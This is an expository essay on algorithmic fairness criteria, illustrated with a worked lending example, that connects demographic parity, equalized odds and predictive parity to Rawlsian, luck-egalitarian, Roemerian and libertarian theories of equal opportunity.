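# How algorithmic fairness criteria encode egalitarian, desert-based and libertarian political theories

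## The fairness criteria and a worked lending example

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions about people treat them fairly. It draws on computer science, law and philosophy. Banks use such predictions to decide whom to lend to, employers to decide whom to interview, and some American courts to help set bail. A statistical model learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. For example, it may use records of which borrowers repaid to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. The model can work well on average but worse for one group than another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit-scoring model that maximises profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect the effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods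 based on who lived there.

Computer scientists have mostly responded to such worries by defining fairness criteria, which are statistical conditions that a system either meets or fails and that anyone with the right records can check. Ferrara counts two of them, demographic parity and equalized odds, among the foundations of the field, but criticises how auditors apply them.

Political philosophers had spent decades asking which differences between people can justify differences in what they get. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and John Roemer's *Equality of Opportunity* among the earlier works related to its own. Anyone testing a lender for fairness faces the philosophers' question when choosing whom to compare. Comparing repayers in one group with repayers in another assumes that repayment is a relevant difference,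 while comparing all the applicants in each group, whether or not they repay, assumes that it is irrelevant or at least isn't decisive.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, rightly complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Demographic parity, for example, is also called statistical parity, equal acceptance rates and group fairness, and some writers use those terms for different things.

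### Outcomes, scores and decisions

A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. The outcome is Y, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if the applicant defaults. The bank does not know Y when it decides, so it uses a model that turns features such as income and credit history into a score S, an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank then turns the score into a decision, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), usually by picking a cutoff. Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts repayment and the bank lends, and Ŷ = 0 means that the bank refuses. G is the applicant's group, such as a racial group. The conditional probability P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A who get a loan.

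The base rate of a group is the share of its members who actually have the predicted trait, P(Y = 1 | G). Here it is the share who would repay. Base rates often differ between groups, and most of the difficulties in algorithmic fairness arise from these differences.

The word "positive" can mislead, because it means only that Y or Ŷ equals 1. In lending, a positive prediction is good news for the applicant, and a false positive is someone who gets a loan and then defaults. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studies criminal defendants and sets Y = 1 for those who reoffend, so a positive prediction is bad news for the defendant. A false positive is then someone marked as high risk who would not have reoffended. The formulas are the same in both settings, but the errors hurt different people.

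### The bank and its 600 applicants

Groups A and B each send 300 applicants to the bank. The model scores each applicant high or low. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would repay a loan. Half of A's applicants score high, but only a third of B's do. The bank lends to every high scorer and nobody else, without considering group membership.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
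| High scorers (the bank lends) | 150 | 100 |
| – repay | 120 | 80 |
| – default | 30 | 20 |
| Low scorers (the bank refuses) | 150 | 200 |
| – would have repaid | 30 | 40 |
| – would have defaulted | 120 | 160 |
| All repayers | 150 | 120 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |

The table includes whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. No real bank has this information, because a lender normally learns only how its own borrowers behaved. Of the group criteria below, demographic parity is the only one an auditor can check in full without these outcomes. For the others, the auditor has to estimate them or find a substitute, such as how the same people handled their debts elsewhere. In this example, we assume the outcomes are known and correct.

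### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The formula for demographic parity does not include the outcome Y, so a lender can check it without knowing who repaid. Our bank fails this criterion because it lends to 150 of the 300 applicants in A (50%) but only 100 of the 300 in B (33.3%). It also fails a looser test, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, because group B's rate is only two thirds of group A's. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) report this test from earlier work, which based the 80% threshold on a rule of thumb in the legal literature.

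Better prediction would not solve this problem. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would lend to exactly the 150 repayers in A and the 120 in B, so its lending rates would be 50% and 40%. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. They also object that a lender could satisfy the criterion by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each.

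### Equalized odds and true-positive-rate parity

Equalized odds compares people who turn out the same way. It holds when groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The true positive rate, in the first line, is the share of actual repayers who get a loan. It is 80% in A (120 out of 150) and 66.7% in B (80 out of 120), so the bank turns away one in five of A's repayers and one in three of B's.

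The false positive rate, in the second line, is the share of actual negatives whom the model predicts to be positive. Here it is the share of defaulters who get a loan: 30 out of 150 in A, or 20%, and 20 out of 180 in B, or 11.1%. So the bank fails both halves of equalized odds, and in the same direction. If a loan is a good thing to have, members of B do worse whether or not they would have repaid. (If a loan that ends in default leaves the borrower worse off, the second gap works in B's favour. The formula is silent on that.)

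The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives, as Leben (2020) writes it in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* wrongly divides the false positives by everyone *predicted* to have the trait. On that wording, the rate is 30 out of 150 for A and 20 out of 100 for B, which is 20% in both groups, and the disparity disappears. This fraction measures how often a positive prediction is mistaken. If it were the false positive rate, two groups with equally reliable positive predictions would always have equal false positive rates, and much of the argument over these criteria could never have arisen.

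Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds, also proposed keeping only the first of its two conditions. They reasoned that in many settings the outcome Y = 1 is the one that seems to earn the benefit, so one might require only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group, and require nothing about those who would default. They called this weaker condition "equal opportunity", but philosophers already use that name for a political ideal with several rival versions, so "true-positive-rate parity" is clearer here. The bank fails this condition because it approves 80% of the people who would repay in one group and 66.7% in the other.

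Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) state a version of equalized odds for scores rather than decisions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Under this version, people with the same outcome should have the same average score in each group. If a high score counts as 0.8 and a low score as 0.2, repayers average 0.68 in A and 0.60 in B, while defaulters average 0.32 in A and about 0.27 in B. The gap between the groups is therefore present in the scores before the bank chooses a cutoff.

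### Predictive parity and calibration within groups

Turn the conditional probability around and the picture changes. Predictive parity starts from the prediction and asks how often it comes true. It holds when a given prediction is correct equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G = A) = P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G = B)

Chouldechova uses the name for the first line only, while Leben lists the two as separate criteria. The bank meets both criteria. Of the loans it made, 120 out of 150 were repaid in A and 80 out of 100 in B, which is 80% in each group. Of the people it refused, 120 out of 150 would have defaulted in A and 160 out of 200 in B, again 80%. A loan officer can therefore trust the model's prediction about an applicant equally in either group.

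Calibration within groups is the corresponding condition for scores. In every group, the share of people with score s who turn out positive is s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Calibration requires that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay, in both A and B. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this requirement on practical grounds. If a score of 0.8 meant 90% repayment in one group and 70% in the other, a decision-maker who knew this would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. Chouldechova's looser definition requires only that a score reflect the same likelihood in each group, even if that likelihood differs from the score. The bank's model, whose two scores are 0.8 and 0.2, satisfies both definitions.

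Calibration and predictive parity are equivalent when a score has only two values and the cutoff lies between them, but they can differ when it has more. Suppose the bank used a finer score and lent to everyone at 0.6 or above. In A, 100 borrowers have a score of 0.9 and 50 have a score of 0.6. In B, 50 have a score of 0.9 and 100 have a score of 0.6. Every score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the bank gets back 120 of its 150 loans in A (80%) and only 105 of its 150 loans in B (70%), because more of B's borrowers have the lower score. Hardt and colleagues observe more generally that equal repayment rates at each score do not guarantee equal rates among everyone above a cutoff.

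These criteria all constrain group averages. Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness instead requires that any two people who are similar for the purpose of the task, by some agreed measure, receive similar decisions.

### One policy, conflicting verdicts

The bank's single rule passes predictive parity but fails both demographic parity and equalized odds. Low scorers make up a larger share of group B, and some low scorers would have repaid, so a larger share of B's repayers fall below the cutoff (40 of 120, against 30 of 150 in A).

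Real credit data show much the same pattern. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and they imagined a lender who profits from anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With one cutoff for everybody, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not have defaulted. They calculated that the single cutoff would earn this lender 99.3% of the maximum profit, true-positive-rate parity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Those percentages would not carry over to an actual bank, because they depend on the assumed cost of a default and on a broad definition of it (default on any account is far more common than default on a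 particular new loan). The finding that the criteria require different lending policies is more robust.

The criteria that conflict also vary from case to case. Leben invents a parole tool that labels half of the white prisoners and half of the black prisoners "high risk". In each group, 90% of those labelled high risk would reoffend, so the tool meets both demographic parity and the positive half of predictive parity. But it wrongly flags about 17% of the black prisoners who would not reoffend, compared with about 10% of the white ones. The 2016 public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, arose from a similar mismatch. Theorems published soon afterwards showed that some such conflicts are unavoidable whenever base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect.

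Hardt and colleagues give a reason to doubt that more data of this kind would answer the question. In one situation they describe, the best available score relies partly on group membership, or on a proxy for it such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the best score relies only on wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to be unequally distributed between the groups. The first looks like profiling and the second, on its face, does not. They then choose the numbers so that outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both situations, which means that every criterion computed from those three quantities must give the same result for both scores. The lending table has the same limitation, because it leaves out what the model measured and why fewer members of B score high.

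Chouldechova remarks that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* that each criterion rests on its own moral assumptions about the people subject to the decision, and so suits some uses and not others. The choice to look at groups also needs a defence. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* opens with the questions of why group-level differences should concern us and which groups matter.

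The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not decide between the criteria. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. In the lending example, the bank refused 40 people in group B who would have repaid. Compared with the repayers in group A, they belong to a group that the bank refuses far more often. Compared with the low scorers in group A, they were treated the same way, on equally good evidence. Across all applicants, the bank approved half of those in group A but only a third of those in group B. Applying the maxim therefore requires a reason why one of these comparisons, rather than the others, matters morally.

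## Rival theories of what equal opportunity requires

Nearly all philosophers who write about equal opportunity accept that some people will get better jobs, university places or loans than others. They disagree about what makes such a difference acceptable, which we can call the justifier. Possible justifiers include being the best-qualified applicant and responsible choice. A person's circumstances are the factors we don't hold that person responsible for, such as race or parental income. The theories differ over how many other factors count as circumstances.

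The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* orders the theories by how many factors count as unfair obstacles, from "formal" theories with few to "substantive" theories with many. It also distinguishes equal opportunity as a rule for whoever hands out a position, such as a ban on considering an applicant's sex, from equal opportunity as a condition of a whole society in which, say, class holds nobody back. An employer can follow the rule perfectly even when society falls far short of the condition, which no employer can bring about alone.

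### Formal equality of opportunity and the warrior society

The thinnest account of equal opportunity requires only that no law or threat keep anyone out of advantaged positions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published 1971), Rawls describes formal equality of opportunity roughly as everyone having at least the same legal rights of access to these positions. Officials can get round even this requirement. In the United States, literacy tests and "grandfather clauses", which favoured men whose grandfathers had voted, kept black citizens from voting without mentioning race.

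The fuller version, also known as careers open to talents, also requires that nobody discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and that the position go to the best-qualified applicant. The justifier is then the applicant's current, relevant qualifications, however the applicant acquired them. Heidari and colleagues describe a society in which prejudice against female students keeps many women out of higher education. An employer there who requires the same degree from men and women satisfies formal equality of opportunity.

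The best-known objection comes from *The Idea of Equality*, a 1962 essay by Bernard Williams (2005). Williams imagines a society in which warriors have great prestige, need great physical strength, and have always come from certain wealthy families. Reformers open recruitment to everyone through a competition, but the same families still supply nearly all the warriors because the poor are too undernourished to be strong. When the reformers complain, the wealthy answer that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is merely unfortunate that the poor are also weak.

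The wealthy are right by the formal standard. Williams thinks most people would still find their answer feeble and even cynical, because everyone knows that poverty causes undernourishment, which causes weakness, and the society could do something about the distribution of wealth. He concludes that a system falls short of equal opportunity when one section of society does worse because of a disadvantage that further reform could remove. His real-world example was the eleven-plus exam, which selected children for Britain's grammar schools and in which success rose with social class. Suppose Smith and Jones sit the same exam at eleven, Smith having grown up in favourable conditions and Jones in unfavourable but "curable" ones. The examiners apply the same standard to both, but Williams would count those conditions as part of how society treats the boys rather than part of who they are.

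A defender of the formal rule can give a better reply than the wealthy families did by pointing out that the recruiting officer does not control who eats, and that an army of weak recruits will lose its battles whatever made them weak. This is a good reason to select recruits by strength, but it does not show that the poor had an equal opportunity. Some philosophers therefore hold that selecting the best qualified is appropriate only when everyone has had an equal chance to become qualified.

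Who counts as "best qualified" can also depend on a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unprejudiced restaurant owner whose customers are racists. A waiter from a minority they despise will drive them away, so that waiter is worse qualified by the owner's main criterion, repeat custom. The rule against discrimination and the rule that the best qualified should win now point to different candidates. A defender of formal equality can answer that some customer reactions are legitimate grounds for hiring (a comedy club may prefer comedians its audience finds funny) and others are not. But that distinction requires a moral judgement about which qualifications should count, which cannot be derived from the employer's interests.

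### Rawls's fair equality of opportunity

Rawls keeps the open competition and adds that everyone should have a fair chance to qualify for it. Under his principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, wherever they start in society. Differences in talent and willingness can therefore justify unequal prospects, while social class is a circumstance that should not affect them. Rawls thought a society would have to prevent excessive accumulations of wealth and design its schools to even out class barriers to achieve this.

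An extension of the warrior story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much Rawls's condition can demand. Suppose the society now feeds every child properly, but only the schools of the rich teach agility and swordsmanship. The government adds those lessons everywhere, and rich parents respond by hiring private tutors. At each stage, a poor child still has a worse chance of becoming a warrior than a rich child who is equally talented and keen, so the society has not met the condition.

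Rawls denied that talented people deserve to be richer, though readers sometimes take the principle to mean that they do. He called the distribution of natural talent a lottery whose outcome is "arbitrary from a moral perspective", and saw no more reason to let it settle people's incomes than to let class settle them. Talent and willingness can justify giving one person a surgeon's post ahead of another, but they do not by themselves justify the surgeon's salary. His theory therefore adds the difference principle, under which the better prospects of the well-off are just only if they also improve the prospects of the worst-off.

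The most damaging objection is that class shapes talent and willingness too. A child whose parents and teachers expect little may never develop an ability, or may stop trying. If we compare people by the abilities and motivation they have as adults, we let part of the effect of class justify inequality. If we compare them by the talent and drive they had at birth, we need measurements that nobody knows how to make, and we may favor people who are not qualified. For example, a tall, athletic person who has never played basketball may have great native talent for it but would not be well qualified for the team.

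Rawls conceded that even the willingness to make an effort depends on "happy family and social circumstances", and that a society can carry out his principle of fair equality of opportunity only imperfectly as long as some form of the family exists. He gave two replies. The first was that the principle requires equal prospects between sectors of society, not between every pair of individuals, so differences among families of the same class do not violate it. The second was that the difference principle makes perfect equality of opportunity less urgent, because it limits what the winners can gain at the expense of the losers. Both replies make the problem less serious but do not remove it. The first also creates another problem, because a principle defined only in terms of class can leave out the ways in which race and gender hold back people's training and ambitions.

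### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarians argue that nobody deserves a head start from natural talent any more than from rich parents, so neither should determine how well people's lives go. They count talent as a circumstance and hold that only responsible choice can justify one person having less than another.

Luck egalitarians rely on a distinction that Ronald Dworkin drew in 1981 between option luck and brute luck. Option luck, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out". Brute luck is the outcome of risks that nobody took deliberately. Someone who buys a share that then rises has good option luck, while someone struck by an unpredictable meteorite has bad brute luck. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) describes the basic egalitarian impulse as the wish to stop brute luck and exploitation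 from influencing who gets what. Equal chances would not be enough to do this. A compulsory lottery that made a few people rich and left the rest poor would give everyone the same chance, but the losers would not have chosen their poverty.

Luck egalitarians disagree about what to compare. Richard Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare, meaning enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. Cohen proposed equal access to "advantage", which includes welfare but is broader. Dworkin compared resources. According to the doctoral thesis *Essays on Responsibility Sensitive Egalitarianism*, he wanted people's shares to reflect their ambitions but not their endowments.

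Cohen illustrates the role of choice with two people who each need twice the normal income to reach an ordinary level of welfare. One buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market. The other needs kidney dialysis. Cohen objects on egalitarian grounds to making other people pay for the first man's habits, which the man could easily have changed, but not to making them pay for the second man's treatment. He disagrees with Dworkin about people who never chose their expensive tastes. Comparing resources alone leaves these people to bear the cost of their tastes, and Cohen thinks this penalises them for bad luck.

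Critics object that people choose from unequal options and did not choose their own characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two young women deciding between university and a low-paid job. Sydney, whose rich parents can pay her fees, goes to university, while Miriam, whose parents struggle with their bills, takes the job. Sydney later earns far more, partly because of their choices and partly because of their families. Upbringing and genes may also have affected how ambitious each of them was. Cohen admitted that such judgements can be hard. Some people are so grumpy that cheering them up takes extra resources, and it is often unclear whether to blame or pity them.

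A luck egalitarian can reply that Miriam's case supports the principle, since her parents' poverty is brute luck and the principle condemns whatever part of the gap comes from it. If her mother were gravely ill and needed expensive medicine at once, university would not have been a reasonable option for Miriam at all, and most of her later disadvantage would count as brute luck. This is a fair answer to the charge that luck egalitarians blame people for hard choices. It leaves them with the practical problem of separating choice from luck in millions of lives. They also need some account of how much should follow from a choice. A parent who stays at home to care for two children will earn less than one who goes out to work, but nothing in the distinction between choice and luck establishes that the market sets the right price for care. (Relational egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson reject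 the whole approach, because they think equality is about how people treat one another.)

### Roemer's rank rule

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to measure responsible choice without having to know what people were thinking. He compares each person only with others in the same circumstances, because hours of study or years of schooling are poor measures of effort when some people study under much worse conditions than others.

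The policymaker first decides which factors are circumstances, then groups people who share the same circumstances into "types" and ranks the people within each type by effort. Two people of different types count as having tried equally hard if they have the same rank within their types, even if one did far more in absolute terms. Policy should then give people of equal rank the same prospects whatever their type, but may leave differences between ranks in place. The policymaker compares ranks because the spread of effort within a type is a fact about the type. If the children of poor parents study less on average, each child is responsible for their place relative to that average but not for the average itself.

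Heidari and colleagues set out both Rawls's principle and Roemer's in the notation of economics. Let c stand for a person's circumstances and e for effort, which is the economists' shorthand for everything that may justify inequality and can therefore include talent. Under a given policy, F(u | c, e) is the share of people with circumstances c and effort e who end up with a utility, or level of wellbeing, of u or less. Rawls's principle, on their account, requires that for every level of effort and any two sets of circumstances c and c′:

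F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

For Roemer's principle they replace the amount of effort with π, a person's rank in the effort distribution of his or her own type, which runs from 0 to 1:

F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π)

They illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance.

| Applicant | Gender | Years of education | Rank within own gender |
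|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Woman | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | Woman | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | Man | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | Man | 5 | 2nd |

The first equation compares Alice with Bob. Because they have the same amount of education, it requires that they have the same job prospects, so an employer's sexism may not put Alice at a disadvantage. The second equation compares Alice with Ben, because each ranks first in education within their own sex, and Anna with Bob. A policy that satisfies it may give Bob a worse job than Alice even though they spent the same number of years in education. The men average six years of education and the women four, and Roemer's rule attributes that whole gap to circumstance.

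The first equation expresses Rawls's own view only if years of education are a good measure of talent and willingness. If the schools discouraged girls, Alice may have needed more of both than Bob did to complete five years. Rawls's principle would then compare her with a man of equal talent and willingness, who might well be Ben. Giving the same prospects to people with the same schooling, however they came by it, is closer to formal equality of opportunity. Heidari and colleagues state that effort must be inherent to the individual and unaffected by circumstances, a condition that years of education rarely meet.

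Roemer's rule is the most developed answer to the objection that circumstances shape effort. Rawls had observed that better-endowed people are more likely to strive conscientiously, and thought there was no way to discount for their good fortune. Roemer's rule does so by ranking people within types, but it corrects only for the circumstances on the policymaker's list. If Alice's parents were rich and Anna's were poor, a rule that ranks them only against other women credits Alice with effort that her parents' money made easier. Conversely, if men and women freely made different choices about schooling, the rule would wrongly treat the difference between their averages as luck.

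Adding more circumstances to the list fixes the first error, but each type then contains fewer people. Once every type has a single member, everyone holds the same rank within their type, and the rule requires equal outcomes for all. Williams reached a similar conclusion by imagining that surgeons could alter even inherited differences in ability, so that everything about a person was controllable. He remarked that equality of opportunity and absolute equality would then seem to coincide. Roemer proposes that each society decide democratically which circumstances to list. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that voters must settle most of what philosophers dispute before his formula can measure unfairness.

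Ben has two more years of education than Alice. If those years make him better at the job, an employer may object that a policy giving them equal prospects departs from choosing the best qualified. Whether the policy also denies Ben something he is owed depends on whether being better qualified entitles a person to a job.

### Merit, desert and entitlement

Merit, desert and entitlement are different, though people often use the words interchangeably in everyday argument. Merit, in the sense that matters for formal equality of opportunity, is being the best qualified for a position, which usually depends on how well someone is likely to perform in the future. A mathematics department that wants the strongest graduates should admit the applicants who will be best at mathematics by the end of the course, and their school grades matter only as evidence of that. Desert is what a person is owed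 because of something he or she did or is, such as effort or contribution. Entitlement is a claim someone has under a set of rules or through ownership, whether or not he or she is qualified or deserving.

Suppose the owner of a bakery dies and leaves the business to a nephew who has never worked there. The head baker built up its trade over thirty years but is now too ill to run it. A young assistant would run it better than anyone. The assistant has the most merit, the head baker has the strongest claim of desert, and the nephew has the entitlement. A luck egalitarian would add that the nephew's inheritance is brute luck.

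Rawls uses a more familiar case to separate desert from entitlement. After a match, people sometimes say that the losing side deserved to win. They mean that the losers showed more of the skills the game calls for but had bad luck, not that the winners should hand over the trophy. The example does less to separate desert from merit, because the losers' desert here consists in having played better.

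Rawls denied that a just society would distribute income according to moral desert. He argued that competitive wages partly follow contribution, but that the value of a contribution depends on supply and demand, and nobody thinks singers become less deserving when the public no longer wants to hear them. Robert Nozick and Friedrich Hayek, both prominent defenders of free markets, also denied that market rewards follow desert. Anyone who defends high earnings as morally deserved therefore needs a different argument from theirs.

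Rawls thought that rewarding effort comes closest to rewarding desert, but he rejected it because abilities and opportunities influence how hard people try, which was also a problem for his own principle. A defender of desert can reply with Rawls's own example of a losing team that deserved to win. The players did not earn their reflexes or their childhood coaching, but they still deserved to win because of how they played. So people may deserve something for what they do even if they did not deserve the capacity to do it. This reply works well for prizes and praise but is less convincing for incomes, because someone who lacked the coaching may also be unable to pay the rent. Some luck egalitarians also leave room for desert. In a passage quoted by Mises Daily, Cohen calls an inequality unfair unless it is justified by "some choice or fault or desert" of the people affected.

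For Rawls, people acquire claims that others must honour by doing what the public rules of a just scheme encourage, so the nephew has a just claim to the bakery only if the law of inheritance belongs to such a scheme. Libertarians, as Heidari and colleagues summarise their position, hold that people may do as they please with what they legitimately own, short of force, fraud, theft or damage to others, and that whatever results from their free choices is just. On this view, the nephew's claim is just because his aunt owned the bakery and gave it to him. The history of the bakery's ownership justifies his good fortune, so no trait of his has to.

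Rawls argues against any such view that today's holdings are the cumulative effect of earlier ones, which were shaped by accident, social conditions and inherited talent. To accept the market's results as just, we would have to accept the starting positions as just too. A libertarian can answer that being unlucky is not the same as being wronged. If the wealthy families in the warrior society acquired their food honestly, they do not wrong the poor by being richer, and taking the food would wrong them. Nozick was unimpressed by the essay in which the warriors appear. According to Pomona College's *Williams on Equality* (2024), he thought its argument amounted to the familiar claim that society should ensure that people have what they need. But the libertarian answer holds only if the families' wealth was honestly acquired. If their ancestors took the land by force, there are libertarian grounds,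 too, for challenging the families' claim to the harvest.

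## How a formula comes to carry a moral assumption

Theories of equal opportunity are about what justifies differences between people. A fairness criterion is an equation between rates, but its choice of whom to compare connects it to those theories. A parity criterion takes people who are alike in some variable, sorts them by group, and requires the groups to fare equally well. It places no limit on how differently people may fare when they differ in that variable. Anyone who calls a decision fair because it meets the criterion is therefore assuming that differences in the variable justify differences in how people fare.

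Demographic parity compares all the applicants in one group with all the applicants in another, so no difference between the applicants can justify a gap in lending rates. Equalized odds compares applicants from different groups who have the same outcome Y (repayment or default), so it allows a lender to approve repayers much more often than defaulters. Someone who calls equalized odds fair must think that repayment can justify that difference.

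Predictive parity compares people with the same prediction Ŷ. They have all received the same loan decision, so the criterion compares how often each group repays, not how often each group gets a loan. To read it as a rule about who gets what, we have to treat the prediction as the justifier and repayment as the benefit, which is a much stranger idea.

An engineer can compute all these rates just to find out where a model goes wrong. The moral assumption comes in only when somebody uses them to call the model fair.

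### What people deserve and what they get

Heidari and colleagues turned this connection into a general framework. Their running example is a business owner who sets salaries using a model that predicts what pay would improve each employee's performance.

Heidari and colleagues first divide the model's information about a person into two parts. The circumstances, z, might include race, gender and perhaps postcode. The accountability features, w, are those that may justify a difference in treatment, such as job-related education and experience. They leave it to experts and the people affected to decide which features belong in each part, and assume that this has already been done.

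Next come two quantities. D is the benefit a person ought to receive given the accountability features alone, such as the salary that someone's experience warrants. Heidari and colleagues call it "effort-based utility", but "deserved utility" is clearer, because economists use "effort" so broadly. Nobody can observe D directly, so it has to be estimated from the person's features, the outcome and sometimes the model itself. A is the actual utility, meaning the benefit the person gets from the model's prediction. The difference between them is the person's advantage:

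U = A − D

An employee whose salary is higher than her experience warrants has a positive advantage, and one whose salary is lower has a negative advantage. The model is fair if people with the same deserved utility have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their circumstances. For every level d, every amount u and any two sets of circumstances z and z′:

P(U ≤ u | z, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | z′, D = d)

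This is the economists' version of Rawls's principle, with deserved utility in place of effort. Heidari and colleagues focus on advantage because they are interested in a model's mistakes. If the recorded outcomes reflected exactly what people deserved, a perfect predictor would give everyone an advantage of zero. Real models make errors that help some people and hurt others, and fairness requires that equally deserving people have the same chances of being helped or hurt by them.

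To get a particular criterion out of this, we have to say what D and A are. Suppose that in the lending example people deserve a loan if and only if they would repay it (D = Y), and that the benefit is the loan itself (A = Ŷ). A repayer whom the bank refuses then has an advantage of −1, a defaulter who gets a loan has +1, and everyone else has 0. Among repayers, 30 of 150 in A and 40 of 120 in B are at −1. Among defaulters, 30 of 150 in A and 20 of 180 in B are at +1. Making these shares equal is the same as satisfying equalized odds. Heidari and colleagues show that other choices of D and A yield three more criteria:

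| Criterion | Deserved utility D | Actual utility A | Type of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | The same for everyone (say 0) | (Ŷ − Y)², which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone (say 1) | Ŷ, the decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | Y, the outcome | Ŷ, the decision | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | Ŷ, the prediction | Y, the outcome | Luck egalitarian |

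Accuracy parity requires the model to be wrong equally often in every group. Writing down its assumptions shows that it treats all errors as equivalent for the person concerned. Our bank satisfies the criterion, with 60 mistakes among 300 applicants in each group. But the table shows that in A, half of the errors are loans to people who default and half are refusals of people who would have repaid, while in B, two thirds are refusals. Heidari and colleagues object that a criterion that does not distinguish an overpaid employee from an underpaid one is a poor measure of fairness, and this seems right.

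The last column depends on a technical point. In the Rawlsian version, D may depend on the accountability features and the outcome but not on the person's circumstances or the model. Predictive parity breaks this rule because it sets D equal to the model's own prediction. Heidari and colleagues therefore place it under Roemer's rank rule, which allows a policy to affect how effort is distributed, and they treat the two possible predictions as the two possible ranks. (Predictions and ranks do not always line up. An applicant at the 60th percentile of her own group gets a loan if she is in A, where half of applicants do, but not if she is in B, where only a third do.)

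In the formula U = A − D, everyone within a comparison has the same D, so equalising U is the same as equalising A. The moral assumptions lie in the choice of which people count as equally deserving and what counts as a benefit. Using equalized odds, for example, means assuming that everyone with the same recorded outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that the outcome may itself reflect past injustice, and that nobody should use the criterion to test fairness without checking this assumption in each case.

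Heidari and colleagues also tried to show what can happen when the assumptions are wrong. Using data on 1,994 American communities, they trained models to predict violent crime and treated communities where most residents were not white as the protected group. One model followed an existing method that keeps the sizes of over- and underestimates similar in both groups. Another maximised the average utility of whichever group was worse off, subject to a limit on total error. The existing method soon removed the gap in errors but left the worse-off group with a very low average utility. Heidari and colleagues call the possible effect on welfare "devastating", which is more than the experiment can support, because they made up the utility functions and judged the models by the quantity that one of them was designed to maximise. The experiment does show that a model can have similar errors for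 both groups and still produce poor results for the worse-off group.

### From true qualities to recorded ones

Setting D equal to Y also assumes that the records are right. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) had already built a framework around this problem in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They describe a decision as a passage through three "spaces", each a collection of people or results with a measure of the distance between any two of them.

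The construct space contains the qualities the decision-maker would like to base the decision on, such as a college applicant's intelligence or grit. The observed space contains what the decision-maker can record, such as an IQ score or answers to a grit questionnaire. The decision space contains the results, such as admission or predicted college performance. An employer who cares about job knowledge may have to rely on years of experience instead. A court interested in someone's propensity to commit crime may see only a family history of crime, which is a much worse substitute.

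Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Nobody can check this directly because the construct space is unobservable, so the decision-maker has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues identify two such assumptions behind most of the earlier research.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the records are accurate, so that the distance between any two people in the observed space differs from their true distance by at most a small amount, such as 0.01. In college admissions, this means that applicants' abilities can be compared correctly using some combination of grades and test scores.

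"We're all equal" is the assumption that people in every group have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities in the construct space. On this assumption, if one group has lower test scores, the difference must come from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues call this structural bias, meaning that measurement distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African-American students.

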